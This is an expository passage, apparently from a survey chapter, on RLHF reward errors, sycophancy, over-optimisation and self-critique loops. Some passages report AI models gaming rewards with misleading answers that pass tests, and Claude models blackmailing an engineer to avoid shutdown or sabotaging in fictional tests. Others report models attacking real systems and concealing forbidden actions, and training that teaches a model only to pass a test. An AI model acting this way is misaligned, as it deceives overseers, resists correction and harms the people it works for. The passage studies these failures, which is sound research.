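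After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence for them. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a student tried, so its faults were easier to find. The students spent slightly longer on the later model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the faults they missed.

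When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. How much of it came from human judgement is harder to determine. The second reward model for the reading task was trained on assessments made without a time limit, yet the language model trained with it still became more misleading. The assessors may have judged badly, or the reward model may have imitated their judgement badly. The experiment also used models of about 7 billion weights, small by current standards, and judges under time pressure.

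One response is to give raters better tools. The text of the guarantee would help a rater compare replies about the wet phone, and a calculator would help a rater check refunds. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models could help, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, criticising an answer and debating it. They add that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A model that criticises answers for a rater has to find the errors itself, so RLHF with this kind of help depends partly on how reliable the model's criticism is.

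### Sycophancy and human preferences

Sycophancy is the most studied systematic error of this kind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to be helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. With the other features equal, raters tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

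Agreeing with a user is often correct, however. A customer who says that the guarantee covers a faulty battery may be right, in which case a rater who prefers the reply confirming it has made no mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones. It uses a language model to score how far each answer agrees with the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, in three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers at Anthropic, who chose answers as if they had asked the questions themselves. Chatbot Arena comes from users of the website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

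The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's users leaned most towards agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most harm. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Raters therefore do not consistently prefer flattery, and their preference depends on who they are and what developers ask them to judge. The figures do not isolate the effect of agreement, because the more agreeable answer may also have been better written, and in Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come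 from different models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. Using a language model as the judge would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers trained a small model using automated judges whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down. They had deliberately chosen values likely to produce this effect, so the experiment shows only that it can happen.

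Even if preference data favour agreement, they may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured agreement with the user's opinions, and a third looked for excessive validation in replies to people seeking advice or describing their own conduct.

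Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the third test, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training and between 74% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed the scores by at most 4 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training.

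This evidence weakens the claim that human raters made models sycophantic, but does not rule it out. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Other language models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the supervised examples, so raters' tastes may have influenced the three models through those examples. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers were also more strongly associated than the rejected ones with a pattern of internal activations linked to sycophancy. Finally, preference training is supposed to correct a model that has learned from supervised examples to agree too readily, but it won't if raters are indifferent to the fault or mildly like it.

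### Predicting judgements on new answers

Reward models predict comparisons they weren't trained on moderately well. A preference model with 52 billion weights, trained on the same data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, matched the raters' choices about 72% of the time. This is better than it looks, because raters often disagree with one another and no model can predict all of their choices. Sharma and colleagues' statistical model reached 71.3% with just 23 features, so a few general properties of an answer, including agreement with the user, can apparently predict raters' choices about as well as a very large neural network.

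General properties of a reply, such as agreeing with the customer, help predict raters' choices among familiar answers, but they can mislead where they no longer correlate with quality. Suppose 90% of the customers in the comparison data who make a claim about the guarantee are right, and raters judge every case correctly. The agreeable reply then wins nine times out of ten. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones learns to score the agreeable reply higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and does the same for the customer with the wet phone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that data that reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a broad association between agreement and reward.

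More comparisons with the same mixture of claims would not remove this error, because agreeing responses would still win. Correcting it requires more examples of invalid claims, or a way for the reward model to recognise them, such as access to the guarantee's text.

Reward models can also fail on behaviour that the comparisons hardly cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking unethical actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, they used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select training examples in which the model behaved well. This worked worse than using a language model instructed to look for the bad behaviour. They attribute this to the preference model not being well calibrated on appropriate behaviour in such situations.

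### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens because training reinforces answers that get high scores, including those the reward model scores too highly. The more strongly training optimises for the score, the more of these overrated answers the model produces.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the language model moves away from the answers that raters compared, which they probably do.

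In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far quality falls when a language model is optimised against a reward model. This would have required a great many human judgements, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to label comparisons in place of people. They trained other reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the trained reward models, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard score rose to a peak and then declined, even as the trained reward model's score kept rising.

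For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold-standard score followed the curve

gain = d · (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data trained it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and drops to 0.98 when d is 5. By the time d is 10 it is −1.5, and the model is worse than before training. Developers who looked only at the score they were optimising would see steady progress throughout.

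Methods that do without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted their results, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for the methods' tendency to produce long answers did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

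More comparisons allow developers to train further before quality declines, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts. First, a model that stays within a divergence of K from one that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is typically no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the comparisons cannot identify an answer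 that is much more than σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

If 2pM is 10,000, the second part limits the gain to about 4.3σ. With 100 times as many comparisons, the limit is about 5.3σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the permitted divergence in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing it more slowly wastes some of the data, and increasing it faster risks over-optimisation. The same upper limit applies when raters make random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, but the gain the researchers could guarantee then depends on the amount of noise.

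They also tested the pattern with a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of the raters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the substitute rater is correct by definition, so the results measure how well a reward model can stand in for its raters but not what happens when the raters are wrong.

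Aouad and colleagues name two remedies from earlier research, ensembles and pessimism. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that one model's peculiar mistake counts for less. Pessimism lowers an answer's score when the reward model has little evidence about it. Both make the language model less likely to exploit gaps in the data. Neither helps much with a mistake that the raters made consistently, because every reward model in the ensemble will have learned it with confidence.

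Fresh comparisons in each round of training also help only if the raters can recognise the fault. In Wen and colleagues' reading tests, people approved 65% to 70% of wrong answers from models trained with RLHF. If those people had supplied the next round of training data, many of their judgements would have reinforced the errors.

### From training to use

The last premise can fail even if the reward is right throughout training, because users put the model in situations that the training did not include. Kutasov and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025. Most of the training to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF on conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. That had been enough for chat assistants, but when researchers put the models in charge of fictional tasks that involved tools and a conflict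 of interests, they sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage.

The researchers concluded that the main cause was this gap in the training, not a reward that had encouraged bad behaviour. They think that where the safety training offered little guidance, a model falls back on patterns from pre-training, which include many stories about untrustworthy machines.

Training a model on situations similar to a test can improve its behaviour on that test without improving its behaviour more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios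 did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader set of automated audits. It mostly taught the model to pass the test, which made the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem.

Training did carry over when the examples showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving advice, with no tools and no temptation for the assistant itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the benefits of this kind of training.

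Most of these experiments used supervised examples or documents rather than human comparisons, so they are not direct evidence about RLHF. One of them used reinforcement learning, and its result was consistent with the others. The researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools to existing training conversations and varied the system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved faster on the tests of autonomous behaviour. Variety in the training data seems to matter even when it looks superficial.

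In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise extra training to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and developers cannot aim training at a fault that nobody has yet identified.

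Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, the head of a related effort at the same company was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because although Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carries over to situations far from the training data, they found it by trying many variants and admit that they do not fully understand why the successful ones worked. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new round of training will carry over, and have to test it in such situations.

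Even ordinary context can change a model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A retailer that adds customer profiles to its assistant's context could therefore make the assistant more sycophantic than it was when the developer tested it, even though the weights are the same.

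## How a prompted model criticises and revises its own answer

In a critique-and-revise loop, a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. This needs no raters, reward model or training run, so anyone who can write a prompt can use it. But the model does the judging that raters do in RLHF, so mistakes in its criticism can pass into the final answer.

### The Self-Refine loop

SELF-REFINE, the early example by Madaan and colleagues, uses a single model and three prompts, which ask for an answer, for feedback on the answer and for a revision. Write x for the user's request, y for an answer and f for feedback. The procedure is:

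1. y₀ = model(answer prompt, x)
2. fₜ = model(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
3. If fₜ meets the stopping condition, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise, yₜ₊₁ = model(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ), and go back to step 2.

The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and comment so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. Each prompt also contains a few worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt contain comments on a particular phrase or line, each with a proposed change.

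Suppose a customer returns a whole order of a £40 shirt and a £25 scarf, with 20% off both, plus £5 for delivery. The retailer refunds the full amount paid, so the correct total is £65 × 0.8 + £5 = £57. In its first draft, the model discounts only the shirt and gets £32 + £25 + £5 = £62. It then checks each figure against the order and writes that the scarf was also discounted and cost £20. The model revises the total to £57 and finds no errors in a second round of feedback, so the loop stops. The process takes four calls to the model instead of one.

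The loop can also fail in two ways. If the assistant finds no error when it first checks its draft, it offers the customer £62. If the first draft is the correct £57, the assistant may wrongly say in its feedback that the discount also covers delivery, and revise the price to £56.

The drafts and feedback are lost when the conversation ends. The model is just as likely to leave out the discount on the next customer's scarf, and unless the system has saved a note about the mistake, the loop has to catch it again, using the same extra calls.

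### What the loop assumes

The case for such loops has four premises:

1. The model can recognise errors that it failed to avoid.
2. It reports them in its feedback.
3. It can act on a correct criticism.
4. It leaves good answers alone.

The first two are about the model's judgement of its own work, which researchers have measured in separate experiments, and the last two are about how revision affects the answer.

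Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer at first. They argue that, with a well-designed prompt, the first answer should already be the best the model can produce. A criticism then adds text to the context but no information about the problem, and it may push the model towards a worse answer.

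*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds that only some tasks support the usual argument for self-correction, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. In one example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York must produce the whole list from memory, but it can then check the list by asking where each person was born. Few tasks can be split into separate checks this easily.

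### Repaired and spoiled answers

Let p be the share of first answers that are right, a the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

and the loop helps only if (1 − p)a is greater than pb. Suppose p is 0.9 and b is 0.05. Spoiled answers cost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, and only 10% of the answers were wrong to begin with, so the loop has to repair more than 45% of them to come out ahead.

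The requirement gets stricter as the model's first answers get more accurate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the fraction of wrong answers repaired, a, must be more than p/(1 − p) times the fraction of right answers spoiled, b, where p is the fraction of first answers that are right. This factor is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

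Revision can help one model and harm another, even if both correct the same share of their wrong answers (a) and spoil the same share of their right ones (b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.05, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 1.5. If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards a/(a + b), here about 86%, whether it started above or below that level. In practice, a probably falls after the first round because the easiest errors are gone. It may also be lower for strong models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that their remaining errors are "deeper" and harder for them to correct.

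Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split each rate into two factors. The repair rate a is the share of wrong answers that the model decides to revise, times the share of those revisions that come out right. The spoiling rate b is the share of right answers that it decides to revise, times the share of those revisions that come out wrong. For example, a model might revise 60% of its wrong answers and fix three-quarters of those, while revising 10% of its right answers and spoiling half of those. Then a = 0.45 and b = 0.05. If 90% of its first answers were right, revision would leave its accuracy unchanged.

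### Early gains and fairer comparisons

Madaan and colleagues reported gains averaging about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. On a task that required sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Further rounds of revision helped, but by less each time. Averaged over three models, the score on the concepts task rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

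Unlike on other tasks, revision barely improved answers in school mathematics. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers, so it rarely attempted a correction. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then tested reasoning more closely. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

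| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Stopping at the correct answer sets b to zero, so accuracy can only rise. It also gives the model information, because the common-sense questions were multiple-choice and a model that has to try again can rule out the option it chose before. The correct answers are not available in real use, and without them the loop lowered accuracy in all four rows.

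Reitich calculated from the scores how many of GPT-4's mathematics answers the loop could have repaired and spoiled. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, the loop repaired between zero and nine of them and spoiled between eight and 17 right ones. Even the minimum of eight, about 4% of the right answers, was hard to offset with so few errors to repair.

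In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly calculated $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model then reported a calculation mistake that it had not made and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one.

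That prompt implies that the answer has a problem, so the researchers also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The wording mattered a good deal. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, the model's mathematics score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. But none of the three wordings raised either model's accuracy on either task.

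Huang and colleagues also objected to how earlier studies had measured success. A loop calls the model several times, so it should be compared with a method that makes as many calls. The simplest such method is a majority vote over several independent answers. On school mathematics, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. A debate in which three copies of the model criticised one another, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

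Huang and colleagues found a different problem with Madaan and colleagues' concepts task. The original answer prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every concept, whereas the feedback step checked for missing ones. When they added an instruction to use every concept to the answer prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, compared with 67.0% after the whole loop in the original study. Running the loop on these better first answers reduced coverage to 75.1%. For the retailer, this means the refund rules belong in the system prompt, where the model can use them in its first answer. If only the feedback prompt contains them, the loop will seem to help, but a better first prompt might have achieved as much with a single call.

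Kamoi and colleagues found the same two faults in many other studies, which used correct answers in the revision loop or started with weak prompts. In SELF-REFINE, some of the worked examples in the answer prompt did not match the task. In studies of harmful text, the first prompt often failed to ask for a harmless answer. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting itself under fair conditions, except on tasks where answers were unusually easy to check. Revision also worked well with reliable external feedback, which suggested that models could revise adequately but wrote poor feedback on their own answers.

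In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had GPT-3.5 write several answers to each question, criticise each one and then compose a final answer. On questions that people had rated hard, the criticism helped as long as fewer than about half of the first answers were right. On easy questions, it helped only when fewer than about 20% were right. Criticism and revision therefore help most where a model is often wrong, but a user who doesn't know the correct answers can only guess which questions those are. To guide that guess, the researchers suggest looking at how much the sampled answers disagree.

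### Gains on checkable problems

More recent results are more favourable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks with no external feedback. Three were word games. The others were SAT, a type of logic puzzle; BBEH, a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks; and expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Self-correction produced statistically significant gains on all six benchmarks when results were pooled across models.

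The largest gains were on SAT, where checking is far easier than solving. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false". The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. One of the puzzles has 19 variables and 40 conditions, which gives 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to fill in the variables, but checking each one takes only 40 short steps. The revision prompt included an instruction to go through the conditions one by one.

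Stav and colleagues report repaired and spoiled answers as percentages of all questions. On SAT, Mistral Large repaired 32.5% and spoiled 2.1%, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Dividing the percentage repaired by the percentage that was wrong at first gives a, and dividing the percentage spoiled by the percentage that was right at first gives b.

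| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Wrong answers repaired (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Value of a needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 10% |
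| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 18% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers very well on SAT but poorly on BBEH, so a and b describe a model on a particular task, not the model in general. Its score also rose on HLE, but this is little evidence of good judgement. The model discarded 77% of its right answers and still improved overall because only 11% of its original answers had been right. The gain was five questions in 200, which was not statistically significant.

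To find out which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate the 23 BBEH tasks on how easy their answers were to check and how much reasoning they needed. Tasks rated higher on either measure gained more on average, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendation, which was rated low on both measures, lost 4.3.

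Some of these gains may not come from correction. On BBEH, the first prompt told the model to answer with a single letter or a short phrase, whereas the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but reasoning step by step can help a model even so. This is a version of Kamoi and colleagues' objection to weak first prompts, though it applies less to SAT, where the first prompt also asked the model to analyse the formula. Stav and colleagues also did not compare the loop with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. The two methods can be combined, as in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), where the model criticises and revises each of several attempts before a vote. The paper attributes useful gains to both the revisions and the number of attempts.

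Chen, Qu and Wang identify a further problem, which affects reported losses as well as gains. Software usually grades these tests, and it marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in the text. If a length limit cuts off the first response before the final figure and the second response is complete, the grader records a repair, although the model may already have had the right figure. They therefore separated changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the grader could read an answer.

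One study compared 12 combinations of model and task in which the grader often could not read the first answer. Changes in whether the grader could read the answer generally explained more of the change in accuracy than changes to the answer itself. Better prompts, which made truncation less likely, turned an apparent loss into an apparent gain, while the effect on readable answers stayed small. Most of the models had between 0.8 and 12 billion weights, but five tests on two much larger models showed the same pattern, with apparent gains of up to 27.5 points and no net effect on readable answers. Counts of right and wrong answers, such as those in the studies by Huang and by Stav, cannot separate the two effects, so part of the disagreement between those studies may come from formatting.

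Revision does not always improve accuracy on tasks with easily checked answers either. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran SELF-REFINE for one round on several newer models. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0% as it changed 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini corrected 85% of its wrong answers and changed only 13% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy still stayed at 86.7%, because it had started with more than six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

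The same study had more success when the model, instead of criticising its answer, wrote a structured description of the problem, covering its variables, constraints and type, and then solved it again with that description in the context. Average accuracy over five tasks rose for all four main models, including from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The model still judged its own answers, so these results are evidence against criticism as the best use of a second attempt, but not against second attempts in general.

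### Acting on a correct criticism

Early evidence suggested that models could follow good feedback. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which SELF-REFINE had failed to improve a program or a mathematical answer. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often ignored even correct feedback supplied by the researchers, and either repeated its answer or invented a conversation.

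*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested this premise on a much larger scale. It gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check. Some tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases, some required particular words in particular places, and others required a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy them all. Because the feedback was always complete and correct, any failure was a failure to act on it. The run ended with the first successful draft, so the model could not spoil it with further revision.

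The table gives the percentage of tasks that selected models completed, including those they got right at the first attempt.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
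| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so for them the third premise holds on tasks of this kind. Among the weaker models, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights. Better first drafts do not explain the difference, because when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size the same drafts to revise to an exact length, Llama finished between 42.5 and 77.1 points ahead.

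Qwen3 32B could remove more words than the program asked it to, or add fewer. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program asked for ten words fewer or 20 more.

In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. About half or more of the failed runs ended with the same text three times in a row. A model that had repeated itself by the fourth revision was much less likely to succeed later.

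SELF-REFINE keeps all earlier drafts in the context so that the model can learn from them, but those drafts may also encourage repetition. To test this, the researchers took runs that had started to repeat and deleted everything from the context except the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. On the exact-length tasks, GLM-4 9B then produced a new draft at the next step 49 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 5 points, to 8.3%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common.

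These results conflict less with Madaan and colleagues' figure of 6% than they first appear to. Good feedback in SELF-REFINE usually includes the fix, such as a formula to replace a slow calculation. The program's feedback gives the size of the error, such as seven words too many, and the model has to find the words to cut. For the refund, the first kind of feedback would be "the scarf cost £20" and the second would be "the total is £5 too high".

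The tasks also had mechanical rules, and any draft that met them counted as a success, however badly it read. Jiang, Liu and colleagues do not extend their results to subjective goals or incomplete feedback. When a model criticises its own reply to the customer with the wet phone, no program lists the faults, so the feedback may be incomplete, wrong or missing.

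## How well a model judges its own work

The critique-and-revise loop relies on a model finding it easier to recognise faults in its own reply than to avoid them in the first place. This is clearly true for some tasks, because checking the answer takes much less work than producing it. For other tasks, the model has to check its answer with the same mistaken knowledge that produced it.

### When checking is easier than answering

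In a completed Sudoku grid, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but anyone can check it by going through those 27 groups. The check uses only the grid and the rules, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning that led to a mistake. Satisfiability puzzles, where Stav and colleagues found their largest gains from self-correction, work the same way.

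Asking a model to check its answer to a factual question, however, may not correct an error. Suppose the retailer's assistant learned in training that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund, and nothing in its context gives the new limit. When the model checks its answer, it uses the same weights, so "30 days" is again the most probable answer.

A model can catch some of its calculation errors by redoing the calculation. If it gets 20% of refund totals wrong through random slips, and a second attempt is independent of the first, the second attempt will be right for 80% of the wrong totals, and the mismatch will expose the error. But if the model has misunderstood the discount rule, both attempts will produce the same wrong total. Even when a check is easy, the model has to carry it out properly, which DeepSeek-R1 often failed to do in the Game of 24.

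Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the term generation-verification gap for the improvement a model gets from its own verdicts. In its simplest form,

gap = average score of the answers the model selects − average score of all its answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 100 questions, then picks the one it judges best. All four are right on 60 questions, all four are wrong on 20, and two are right on the remaining 20. Picking at random gives 70 right answers on average, and a perfect judge would get 80. A model that picks correctly on 12 of the 20 mixed questions gets 72, a gap of 2 points over random picking. If it picks correctly on only eight, the gap is −2, and picking at random would work better.

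### Picking the best of several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran this test on 14 models, with questions on mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question and chose the best. The researchers compared its choice with a random pick from the same answers. They found no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 tests, and in many the model's choice was worse. The table shows the percentage of right answers in four of the tests.

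| Model and task | Random pick | Model's pick |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3.5, general knowledge | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, mathematics | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, general knowledge | 37.1 | 20.2 |

The GPT-3.5 result is one of the two significant gains. Stronger models tended to choose better but gained only about 2 points at most, partly because they had less to gain. Even a perfect judge could have added no more than 6.4 points to GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score, and less if all its answers to some questions were wrong.

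The models chose the right answer much more often when the researchers made the wrong answers easier to spot. For mathematics questions, the researchers multiplied or divided each wrong answer by 100. For general knowledge questions, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question. So the models could compare answers, but they had trouble spotting their own mistakes, which were plausible enough for the models to generate.

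Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also repeated five of the SELF-REFINE tasks and asked the model to choose between each revision and the version before it. It preferred the revision 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. The figure should have been much higher if the loop had been making clear improvements that the model could recognise. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and Stav and colleagues' gains suggest that newer ones judge at least some kinds of answer better.

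### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

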